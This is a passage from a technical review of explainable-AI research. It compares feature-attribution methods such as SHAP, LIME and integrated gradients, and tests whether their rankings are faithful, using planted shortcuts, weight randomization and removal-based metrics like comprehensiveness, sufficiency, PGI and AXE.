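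The same thing happened with real data. They trained a logistic regression on loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and simulated a lender that denies credit when the estimated chance of default is above 23%. For one denied loan, they let only the loan amount and the applicant's income change. SHAP gave each a score of 0.5, and changing either would have reversed the denial. With a limit 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed to change both, but the SHAP scores were still 0.5 each. The model's log-odds are a sum with no interactions, so the interaction came from the yes-or-no limit.

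The sets have drawbacks too. With all twelve features open to change, this loan had 15 sets, more than most applicants would want to read. Someone has to decide which to show first. Fernández-Loría and colleagues let the user assign a penalty to changing each feature, so that a man warned about a heart attack isn't told only that a woman would not have been warned. This is again a ranking, but it ranks sets by usefulness instead of features by influence. The sets are also of little use for explaining a decision that no one wants to reverse, or an output with no threshold to cross, such as a predicted price.

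Finding these sets still requires a reference input. In the first analysis, changing a feature meant replacing it with the average value among all applicants, and another denied loan had six sets, one of which was the loan amount alone. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues instead used the values expected of otherwise similar approved applicants, a large loan no longer looked unusual, and that applicant had only one set, containing just income.

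## Comparisons of explanation methods on the same prediction

Proofs and small examples show that two methods can order the same influences differently. To find out how often this happens on real data, and how large the differences are, researchers run several methods on the same prediction of the same model and measure how well the rankings match. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare rankings from LIME, integrated gradients, several related methods and attention (the weights with which some language models combine words), and found that the rankings disagreed with one another.

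Krishna and colleagues then ran the comparison that later work usually starts from. Two of their four datasets are tables: COMPAS, with seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. On each table they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two models that each combine many decision trees. The third dataset contains sentences from news articles, which an LSTM, an older kind of neural network for text, sorted into four topics. The fourth contains photographs, which the image classifier ResNet-18 labelled. Krishna and colleagues count eight models in the first version, posted in 2022, but six in the 2024 journal version.

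The study compared six explanation methods. LIME and KernelSHAP (a sampling-based version of SHAP) use altered inputs. The other four use gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input), and Gradient×Input (which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value). Tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be compared on them.

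For methods that rely on sampling, Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably, which took 2,000 samples on the tabular data and 500 on the text. The differences they found are therefore mostly not sampling noise.

### Results on tables, text and photographs

On the COMPAS neural network, the Spearman correlation between two methods' rankings varied widely across pairs of methods and across defendants. In the 2022 version, 10 of the 15 pairs formed by the six methods had a negative correlation for multiple defendants, and the journal version raises the count to 14. Most pairs may still have a positive correlation on average, since a pair is counted if its correlation is negative for several defendants.

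Overlap among the top five features was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but that is weak evidence of agreement because, with only seven features, two random top fives overlap by 0.71 on average and never by less than 0.6.

On COMPAS, the plain gradient consistently agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input consistently agreed strongly with integrated gradients. But each method in the first pair consistently disagreed with both methods in the second. This pattern held for every measure, every length of top list and every model on which the gradient methods could run, including the logistic regression.

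On news text, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Same-position agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They describe this as disagreement in over 90% of the top features, but two lists can still contain many of the same words in different positions. The plain gradient and Gradient×Input, for example, shared 61% of their top words, where random lists for a 44-word sentence would share 25%. Over whole sentences, LIME's correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4. The methods also did not group as they had on COMPAS, because all four gradient methods correlated fairly well with one another.

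The strongest and weakest agreement both occurred on photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of each image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The gradient methods scored single pixels, and the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the scored unit affects agreement. It may well, since a photograph has many pixels and the order among those with tiny scores could be close to arbitrary. But the two correlations come from different pairs of methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of unit size.

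The evidence only partly supports two further explanations for the disagreement, the number of features and the complexity of the model. Methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, possibly because German Credit has more features. When Krishna and colleagues added two larger tables, one with 128 features, overall disagreement didn't change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP matched the other methods much less well on the largest table. Disagreement about the neural network was similar to or stronger than disagreement about the logistic regression, which fits the idea that complex models are harder to summarize. But complexity can't fully explain the disagreement if methods also disagree about a logistic regression, whose log-odds are a plain weighted sum.

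The journal version adds less strict measures of agreement. One gives partial credit when a shared feature is only a place or two off. For the orders a b c d e and b a c e d, it raises top-three agreement from 1/3 to 7/9. Agreement also rose on the real data, but Krishna and colleagues still describe the disagreement as moderate to high.

### Why methods for neural networks disagree

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, repeated the COMPAS comparison and found the same disagreement. They argue that the main cause is how each method measures an effect, and that differences in the quality of the explanations matter less. They sort the methods into four groups:

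- Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change.
- Gradient×Input and similar methods measure a feature's contribution from a reference input built into the method, usually zero.
- Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes differences in output back through the network layer by layer, measure the contribution from a reference input that the user chooses.
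- Methods based on Shapley values measure the contribution relative to the average output over many reference inputs.

To compare the methods, Koenen and Wright trained a network on data generated by the formula y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ plus random noise. The features x₁ to x₄ have average values of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4. If a model has learned the formula perfectly, the scores for the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2.5, x₃ = 1.5 and x₄ = 1 can be calculated by arithmetic.

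| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from the averages | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Shapley value over the population | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

x₂ ranks first in the second row and last in the third and fourth because it is large compared with zero but close to its own average. Interactions, estimation error and doubt about what the model computes can't explain the difference, because this example has none of them.

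The example also explains an odd result in Koenen and Wright's COMPAS comparison. When they compared each feature's scores across all defendants, the methods other than plain gradients correlated highly, even though they ranked a single defendant's features differently. In the formula, moving the reference from zero to the average lowers the score of x₂ by 2 for every input. Methods using these two references would therefore agree perfectly on which inputs have higher scores for x₂, but could still disagree on whether x₂ outranks x₃ for a given input.

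Koenen and Wright go further and call plain gradients unsuitable for explaining individual effects, since the gradient gives x₂ a score of 1 whatever its value. Their conclusion follows if an explanation should divide the output among the features. But someone has good reason to prefer the first row if they want to know which feature would change the output most when altered slightly.

### When two methods truly disagree

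Sarpong and Commey turn this into a general objection. In their view, the most common kind of reported disagreement, such as that between plain gradients and KernelSHAP, compares different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed." They propose four steps before anyone reports a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
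2. Compare what each method means by removing a feature, and which reference input it uses.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on the first three steps.

Krishna and colleagues followed the first step by keeping regions and pixels apart, and did well on the third by checking that more samples wouldn't change the scores. However, most of the pairs of methods they compared fail the second step. For example, a plain gradient has no reference input, while integrated gradients is defined relative to one. Their headline figures are therefore good evidence that switching between popular methods will often change the ranking, but poor evidence that one of the methods has misdescribed the model.

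The first step is harder with transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. These models split text into pieces that may be shorter than a word, and Sarpong and Commey warn that scores for pieces, words and longer spans aren't comparable unless the researcher states how they were grouped. A language model may also respond differently each time to the same prompt, so two methods might be explaining different outputs.

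Sarpong and Commey also state a stronger principle, that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model. This seems too strong. Their own example is a model that computes 1 − e^(−5x), explained at x = 1. The plain gradient is 0.034, so x looks almost irrelevant, while integrated gradients from a reference input of zero gives x a score of 0.993. The scores differ because the output rises steeply near zero and has levelled off by x = 1. For a model that outputs x, both scores would be 1. Anyone who knows what the two methods compute can therefore learn something about the model's shape from the difference between the scores.

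### Regions where the methods agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, use disagreement similarly. They trace the differences between methods that remove features to two sources. The first is how a method credits interactions. Add-one ignores a feature's interactions, remove-one counts them in full and the Shapley value counts them in part. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two such methods remove features in the same way, the difference between their scores for a feature is a weighted sum of that feature's interactions. The second source is the choice between interventional and conditional removal, which matters only when features depend on one another.

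Both sources of disagreement can be weaker in some parts of the data than in others. One of the paper's examples is the model 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₁ averages zero. Over all the data, interventional add-one gives x₁ a score of 0, because the two values of x₂ cancel out, while remove-one gives it 3x₁x₂. Among the inputs with x₂ = 1, the interaction term equals 3x₁, and both rules give x₁ that score. In the same example, x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is high, so interventional and conditional removal give x₄ different scores. Splitting the data by x₃ removes that disagreement as well.

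The GRANITE procedure searches for such splits automatically. It tries up to 40 cut points on every feature, recomputes both explanations on each side of the cut, and keeps the cut that leaves the smallest total gap between the explanations. It then repeats the search within each part, up to a set depth, and undoes cuts that reduce the gap too little. The result is a small decision tree whose branches are regions of the input space.

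Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly rentals in a bike-sharing scheme, with ten features such as hour, temperature and year. They trained three kinds of model, learned the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on separate test data. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Source of disagreement | After one level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
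| Interactions, single predictions | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Interactions, overall importance | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Dependent features, single predictions | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |
| Dependent features, overall importance | 21–26% | 6–10% | 2–5% |

Three levels make at most eight regions, so most of the disagreement on this dataset comes from a few identifiable interactions and dependencies. The main split is between working days and other days. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single score for the hour of the day blends two patterns. The rankings also differ between regions. After the early morning, the year matters more than the temperature on working days but less on other days, so a single ranking for the whole dataset can match only one of these orders.

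The methods agree partly because GRANITE restricts the reference population to the region, which narrows the question. A working-day hour is compared only with other working-day hours, so "working day" itself scores zero because it is the same for every input in the comparison. The percentages also measure gaps between scores, so two features with nearly equal scores could still swap ranks after the gap has shrunk.

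Herbinger and colleagues say that the approach works best when effects change abruptly, as between working days and weekends. Smooth changes can require many regions, which makes the result hard to read. Herbinger and colleagues dealt with interactions and dependent features separately, and removing both at once may also take many splits. Their framework doesn't cover plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which don't remove features, so it doesn't address some of the sharpest conflicts on COMPAS.

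### What agreement is worth

When several methods give the same order, they don't always provide independent evidence for it, because some of them are mathematically related. Sarpong and Commey list proofs that connect them. For instance, KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values if it runs on every combination of features. Koenen and Wright note that in networks made of ReLU units, a very common building block, the basic version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same scores as Gradient×Input. A majority vote among methods can therefore count one answer twice, and adding another near-duplicate could change which order gets the most votes.

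Different methods can also miss the same influence. LIME and KernelSHAP rely on altered inputs, many of which would never occur in practice. As Sarpong and Commey describe, Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model to discriminate on real cases but not on these unrealistic inputs. Both methods then produce explanations that show no sign of discrimination. Their rankings could match closely and place race near the bottom, even if race decided the outcome for every real applicant. Comparing the two rankings wouldn't reveal this, but changing the race on real applications and running the model again might.

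## Tests of whether a ranking is faithful to the model

Changing the applicant's race on a real application and running the model again tests a ranking against the model itself rather than against another method. Judging a whole ranking this way is harder because, for most models, nobody knows the correct order in advance. Some researchers build models for which they know at least part of the answer. Others remove the top-ranked influences and measure how much the output changes. This works for any model, but the result depends on how they define removal and what the ranking is meant to measure.

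### Shortcuts planted in the training data

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a film review that a BERT model classified by sentiment. A gradient method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, Gradient×Input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the model relies on people's names can't tell from these rankings whether the suspicion is right.

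Bastings and colleagues trained models to have such a habit so they could test which methods would reveal it. They inserted made-up tokens, which appeared nowhere in the original data, into copies of real texts and labeled the copies according to those tokens. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also in the text. In the third, two tokens always appeared together and their order determined the label. The altered copies added 20% to the training data. For the two-token versions, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative alone.

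The models had learned the shortcut. On test texts that all contained it, every model got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The high accuracy must therefore come from the planted tokens, and a faithful method should rank them first. The table gives the share of planted tokens in short film reviews that each method ranked at the top (first for a single token, in the first two places for a pair).

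| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
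| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but combine them differently. A model represents each word by a list of numbers, so a word has one rate of change for each number, and a method has to combine these rates into a single score. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares works almost perfectly for BERT. Taking their average lets positive and negative rates cancel, and finds less than half of the planted tokens. Integrated gradients started here from a placeholder token. Starting from zeros lowered its result for a single token in BERT from 0.71 to 0.29, which is also the result for Gradient×Input.

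These results favour the view that some rankings are simply wrong. A developer looking for a shortcut doesn't need to know a token's contribution relative to a list of zeros, even if Gradient×Input measures that accurately. Still, 0.29 is well above chance, since a random guess would find one token in a 20-token review about 5% of the time. No method is best for both models. Gradient length typically found only one token of a pair in the LSTM. On toxic comments, a reader would have had to go through 26 words on average to find both the token and its context, compared with two for BERT. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment once, with a single trained model, so small differences in the table mean little.

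A model may ignore a planted signal, because the original signals are still there. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, addressed this problem using photographs of easily confused bird species. They first replaced the labels with random ones, so that the birds no longer predicted them. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of hue, to every image with a positive label. A model that still predicts the labels of new images must be using the artefact.

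Of the 100 models that Zhou and colleagues trained, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. For these, they measured what share of the image's total absolute score fell inside the region that the artefact could affect. They expected almost 100%. The best method, SHAP, put 69% of its scores in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. An even spread of scores over the image would have put 40% there, so SHAP's result was about halfway between chance and the expected result.

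That standard may be slightly too strict. High accuracy means the decisions depend on the artefact, but the rest of the image could still move the probability from, say, 0.97 to 0.99 without changing any decision. A faithful method would then give the rest of the image some score, so part of the missing 31% could be accurate.

Zhou and colleagues also criticize earlier tests of this kind. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) provides images and models for which the relative importance of features is supposed to be known. But if an object and its background both predict the label, a model may use only the background, and a method that correctly gives the object no importance would score badly. A model can also use the absence of an artefact. If one class has a watermark at the top edge and the other has it at the bottom, a model can recognize the second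 class by the empty top edge, so Zhou and colleagues count scores at both edges as correct.

### Models with known weights

Researchers use two different definitions of the correct score for linear models, even though anyone can read off the weights and such models seem to need no planted signal. The weights show what the model computes, but they don't determine what a score should measure. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) takes each feature's weight times its value as the true score. Other benchmarks use the weights alone, as *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) notes. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 and the values are 1 and 5, the first feature ranks higher by weight, but the second ranks higher by weight times value, with 1.5 against 0.7. Similarly, the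 formula that Koenen and Wright used gave a different set of correct scores for each kind of method.

Rawal and colleagues object to using the weights as the answer key because the key is then the same for every input. They add that different models can also have the same key. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give the same ranking as weights of 0.5 and 0.3, even though the first model relies more heavily on its first feature. This is a good objection to a test of scores but a weaker one to a test of rankings, since both models give the first feature more weight.

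It is also a mistake to test a ranking by which features are related to the target in the world, instead of by which features the model uses. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus the hum of a machine, and a second microphone records only the hum. A model that estimates the loudness of the voice can subtract the second recording from the first. The second recording, taken alone, contains no information about the voice, but the model needs it to remove the hum. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. A faithful ranking has to include it, so a test that requires features unrelated to the target to score zero would reject a faithful ranking. The ranking would also mislead a reader who treated it as a list of features related to the voice.

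Zhou and colleagues come close to this mistake when they propose that features independent of the label should get no score in a well-performing model, because relying on them hurts performance. Relying on such a feature does hurt performance in their example, a white border added to random images, but relying on the second microphone does not. Whether the microphone belongs in the explanation depends on whether the explanation is about the model or about voices. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe and colleagues (2026), for the view that researchers should formally specify the goals an explanation is meant to achieve, and the microphone example supports that view.

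### Replacing the weights with random ones

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes a test that doesn't require knowing the correct ranking. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, runs the explanation method again, and compares the two sets of scores. The two networks compute different things, so a faithful method should give them different scores. For example, the gradient of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the gradient. The paper randomizes the weights all at once, cumulatively through the layers, or in one layer at a time.

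A companion check compares a normally trained model with one trained on shuffled labels. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some methods gave scores that depended on neither the weights nor the training data. It names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which draw heat maps over images. Both had done well on other measures, which suggests that a convincing heat map can depend more on the image than on the model.

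Later work weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the check depends on the images. The paper used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Plain gradients also passed, so this check gives no reason to prefer either method. One possible explanation is that when an image contains only one object, trained and random networks can both produce its outline because there is little else to highlight.

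Passing the check proves little. A method that used the model's weights to generate meaningless random scores would pass, because new weights would give new scores. Failing is more informative, provided that the images allow the method to highlight different things for the two networks.

### Removing the top-ranked influences

For an ordinary model with no planted signal, the usual approach is a removal test. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicted for the input x, and let R be the set of top-ranked influences. Shanklin and colleagues give the formulas for two common measures:

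- Comprehensiveness is s(x) − s(x without R). A large drop is good, because it means that the output depends on the influences the explanation names.
- Sufficiency is s(x) − s(R alone). A small drop is good, because it means that these influences nearly support the output without the rest.

Both measures need a fixed number of top influences, but deletion and insertion curves don't. A deletion curve shows how the output changes as influences are removed one at a time, usually starting with the top-ranked. An insertion curve starts with an empty or blurred input and shows how the output changes as influences are restored in the same order. A good ranking should give a small area under the deletion curve, because the output falls quickly, and a large area under the insertion curve, because the output rises quickly.

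Some tests add noise to features instead of removing them. PGI (prediction gap on important features) is the average absolute change in the output when the test slightly alters the top k features. PGU is the same measure for the unimportant features, where a small change suggests that the ranking is faithful.

The sign of the scores can distort the results of these tests. Koenen and Wright point out that removal tests usually order features by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. If the top-ranked word counts strongly against the predicted class, removing it raises the output, so comprehensiveness is negative even though the method correctly ranked the word as important. PGI uses the absolute change in output, so the same word improves the method's score.

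### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that they create unnatural inputs. A sentence with four words missing or a photograph with a grey hole may resemble nothing in the training data. If the output then drops, the cause may be either the lost information or the strangeness of the input.

The result depends on how the features are altered. Barr and colleagues applied PGI to a neural network trained on a spam dataset, using integrated gradients with several reference inputs. When they altered the features with normally distributed noise, random scores beat integrated gradients with the median reference input. A different way of altering the features changed the order of the reference inputs.

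One reply is to use a replacement that the model has already been trained on. In experiments by Bastings and colleagues, LIME worked better for BERT in most settings when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Deleting the words was worse on average than either. The researchers suspect that the unknown-word token worked better because BERT's training on the classification task included it but not the mask token, though they did not test this explanation.

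A more drastic reply is to retrain the model, so that gaps in the input are normal for it. ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, removes the features a method ranks as important, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Zhou and colleagues object that the new model may use other features to reach the same answer. Suppose the original model uses only x₁, but x₂ would have served equally well. A method that correctly ranks x₁ first will look useless, because the retrained model switches to x₂ and loses no accuracy. The test then measures whether the data contain a substitute for x₁, not whether the original model relies on x₁.

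Another reply is to accept the unnatural inputs, as interventional removal does. This works for a programmer studying what the code does with a value, but less well for an applicant who wants to know why the model treated a real application as it did.

A removal test can also share its assumptions with the method it tests, a problem that none of these replies solves. Rawal and colleagues note that, with a suitable choice of alterations, PGI can match SHAP or LIME exactly and give that method a perfect score. A high score may then show only that the test and the method remove features in the same way.

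### Tests that reverse each other

Two tests can favour opposite rankings even when they remove words in the same way. Suppose a text has three words, and the model's score is 0.1 with all of them removed. Including word A, word B or both adds 0.5. Including word C adds 0.3, regardless of which other words are present. The full text therefore scores 0.9.

| Words the explanation names | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
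|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0 |

Removing A doesn't change the output, because B compensates, while removing C lowers it by 0.3. C should therefore rank first by comprehensiveness. But keeping only A lowers the output by 0.3, while keeping only C lowers it by 0.5, so A should rank first by sufficiency. The figures are exact, and both tests use the same model and the same kind of removal.

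When two words must be named, the best choice still depends on the test. On comprehensiveness, the best single word is C but the best pair is A and B, so no single order of the three words scores best at both lengths.

Averaging over all lengths doesn't remove the conflict. The insertion curve for the order A, C, B passes through 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. The curve for C, A, B averages 0.73, so starting with A scores better on insertion. If deletion starts with the top-ranked word, the averages are 0.53 for A, C, B and 0.43 for C, A, B. Lower is better for deletion, so starting with C scores better on that test.

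Another version of the deletion curve, defined in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026), removes the top-ranked features last and records how far the output has moved. This is the insertion curve read backwards, so if both curves use the same replacement for missing features, they rank all explanations identically, and reporting both adds no evidence. Researchers often replace deleted pixels with zeros but start the insertion curve from a blurred image. Any difference between the two results then comes from the replacements.

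Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen in an ordinary model. Their example has four features, all present, and an output of 20. Adding a feature never lowers the output. Removing each feature on its own lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The researchers compare three explanations on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. In this example, infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the drop in output when only that feature is removed.

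| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The first perfectly predicts the effect of each single removal but scores worst on the other two measures.

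### How often tests disagree in practice

Barr and colleagues compared three measures of faithfulness on five tabular datasets. They generated explanations with three methods, each with four kinds of reference input, and added random scores as a control. The first measure was PGI. The second, ablation, alters the features in ranked order and tracks how the model's performance declines. The third, bottleneck distance, treats all of a method's explanations for a dataset as a cloud of points and measures how similar its shape is to the shapes of the other methods' clouds. The measures ranked the explanations differently, and Barr and colleagues conclude that there is little consensus on what faithfulness is.

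Their detailed results are more encouraging. On all five datasets, ablation and PGI pick the same three best explanations in the same order. They disagree further down the list, but someone who wanted only the best explanation would have got the same answer from either. Only bottleneck distance picks others, and Barr and colleagues themselves say that it contains no notion of faithfulness. It favours explanations that resemble the rest, so if most of the candidates are poor, the winner will probably be poor too.

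PGI is also problematic because its results depend on k. For integrated gradients on the spam data, one reference input did best when Barr and colleagues altered up to 11 features, another when they altered 12 to 41, and a third when they altered more than 41. They found no theoretical reason to prefer any of these values of k.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures with a similar design tend to agree on image classifiers. Measures that insert or delete pixels step by step agree with one another on how to rank methods, as do measures that correlate scores with changes in the output. The three-word example therefore proves that insertion and deletion can conflict, but not that they usually do. The paper also warns that using only a few measures of similar design may bias the choice of method.

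Tests of written explanations also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for a set of commonsense questions. The two tests disagreed on 36% to 54% of the questions, depending on the model. Part of the disagreement arises because the second test is stricter. On average, the explanation passed the first test and failed the second in 104 of 150 disagreements. In the other 46, it failed the first and passed the second, which a difference in strictness can't explain.

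### Unclear claims or poor measurements

One could see disagreement between the tests as a measurement problem. When two thermometers disagree, there is still one correct temperature, and at least one of the thermometers is wrong. On this view, researchers should check the accuracy of each test and discard the bad ones.

Barr and colleagues tested measures of faithfulness on a logistic regression. They started with its true scores (weight times value), then made the explanations less and less faithful by giving a growing share of the inputs scores that belonged to other inputs. The ablation score got steadily worse, as it should. Bottleneck distance barely changed until more than half of the explanations were assigned to the wrong inputs. PGI sometimes rated a more thoroughly shuffled set higher.

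*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) generalizes this approach by defining a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it rates explanation u above explanation v when u is more faithful than v. A measure with a diagnosticity of 0.5 would be no better than chance. The definition requires pairs whose correct order is known, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the study as comparing faithful explanations with random ones.

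Shanklin and colleagues think better measurement can't settle most of the disagreement. They rewrite eight measures in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs to compare with the original, the change in output that counts in the explanation's favour, and the way to combine the comparisons. They call a specific choice of these parts a faithfulness specification. All eight measures check an explanation against the model's outputs, but they are based on different interpretations of what the explanation claims. A list of words could mean that the output depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. A list of scores could also be a set of predictions about how removing each item would change the output. Faithfulness requires the explanation's claim to be accurate, so they consider the requirement incomplete until someone specifies the claim.

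The three-word example supports them, because the reversal remains even without sampling noise, unnatural inputs or doubt about the model. Comprehensiveness correctly shows that the output would survive without A, and sufficiency correctly shows that A alone supports the output better than C alone. High diagnosticity wouldn't help choose between the two measures, since both can reliably score faithful explanations above random ones and still disagree about A and C.

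Zhou and colleagues treat the same situation as an error in the test. They say that if either of two features is enough, a removal test wrongly scores whichever is removed first as useless. In the three-word example, comprehensiveness gives A a score of 0, the same as a word that the model ignores. Their objection is sound if the explanation claims to list every word that matters in some combination, but the score is accurate if the claim is about whether the output would drop without A. This is roughly what Shanklin and colleagues would predict.

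Shanklin and colleagues make a weaker argument when they say that, because their form reproduces each measure exactly, the measures must differ in what they define and not in how well they measure it. The same reasoning would clear a broken thermometer, since one can always define a quantity that it measures perfectly. Such a definition matters only if someone has a reason to want that quantity. People have reasons to want comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it is harder to imagine who would want to know the average effect of a small amount of noise on exactly 11 features. Shanklin and colleagues themselves accept that some choices, such as the reference input, may be a matter of measurement in one setting and of meaning in another.

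The shuffled explanations clearly show poor measurement. An explanation that belongs to a different input is worse on any sensible reading of its claim, so a measure that rates it higher has failed. Both views are therefore right about part of the evidence. When two tests still conflict after the claim and the meaning of removal are fixed, at least one of them is inaccurate. But more accurate measurement won't resolve a conflict between tests of different claims, and two opposite rankings may each pass the appropriate test.

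### Rankings built to score well

A researcher who has chosen a test can also search directly for the ranking that scores best on it. Møller and colleagues do this for the insertion curve. They leave the original model unchanged and train a second network to score each feature of an input. At each training step, they choose a random number k, keep the k highest-scoring features, mask the others, and run the original model on the result. They then update the second network to bring this output closer to the output for the full input. Because k varies over all possible sizes, the training improves the area under the whole curve.

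Choosing the top k is an all-or-nothing step, so it gives the network no gradient to learn from. Møller and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to the scores and then using a smooth approximation of the selection. After training, the network produces a ranking in a single pass. They report that these rankings score higher on insertion and deletion than those of existing methods, do well on other measures, and pass the check with random weights.

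A high insertion score means that restoring the features in this order, on this background, quickly reproduces the model's output. That is a reasonable thing to want, and in this respect the optimized ranking is more accurate than a ranking with a lower score. Møller and colleagues make the value of their method conditional on accepting such curves as a measure of faithfulness.

They also prove that the ranking with the highest score on the curve gives the best set of features at every size, provided that the best set of each size contains the best smaller set. Interactions between features can break this condition. Suppose word A adds 0.3 alone, while words B and C add 0.6 together and nothing separately. The best single word is then A, but the best pair is B and C. No ranking can put A first and also have B and C as its top two, so even the highest-scoring ranking misses the best set for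 at least one size.

Optimizing for a test also makes the test weaker evidence. A high score on the insertion curve is some independent confirmation only if the method wasn't designed to maximize the curve. A network trained to maximize it may have found partly masked images to which the model responds strongly for reasons that don't apply to the full image. Success on tests that don't involve masking, such as planted shortcuts, would be better evidence against this than success on another removal test.

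### Testing a ranking on real cases only

AXE, the test that Rawal and colleagues propose, avoids unnatural inputs. For each case, it takes the n features ranked highest in the explanation and finds the k real cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original case. The AXE score is the share of correct predictions. If the top-ranked features are the right ones, cases that match on them should get the same output.

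Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on the attack by Slack and colleagues, which hides a model's discrimination by race or sex from LIME and SHAP. They wrote one set of explanations that correctly named the protected feature and others that named a harmless decoy. A good test should score the correct explanations higher. AXE did so in all ten combinations of dataset, attack and decoy, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven.

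In one case from the German Credit data, PGI was 0.032 for the correct explanation and 0.148 for the decoy. PGI alters the features and runs the model on the results, so the attack works on it the same way it works on LIME. AXE gave the correct explanation 1.00 and the decoy 0.68. The 0.68 isn't evidence that the decoy mattered, because when one output is more common than the other, always guessing it is right more than half the time.

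This is good evidence that AXE resists one attack, but the test was easy in another respect. On real cases, the manipulated models used only the protected feature, so that feature predicted the output almost perfectly. When a model combines several features, how well a feature predicts the output can be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. If sex and occupation matched perfectly in the data, AXE would give the same score to an explanation that named either, even if the model used only sex. In the two-microphone example, the model subtracts the hum recording every time, but that recording alone doesn't predict the output, so with n = 1 AXE would score it no better than an irrelevant feature. With n = 2, the two recordings together would predict the output well.

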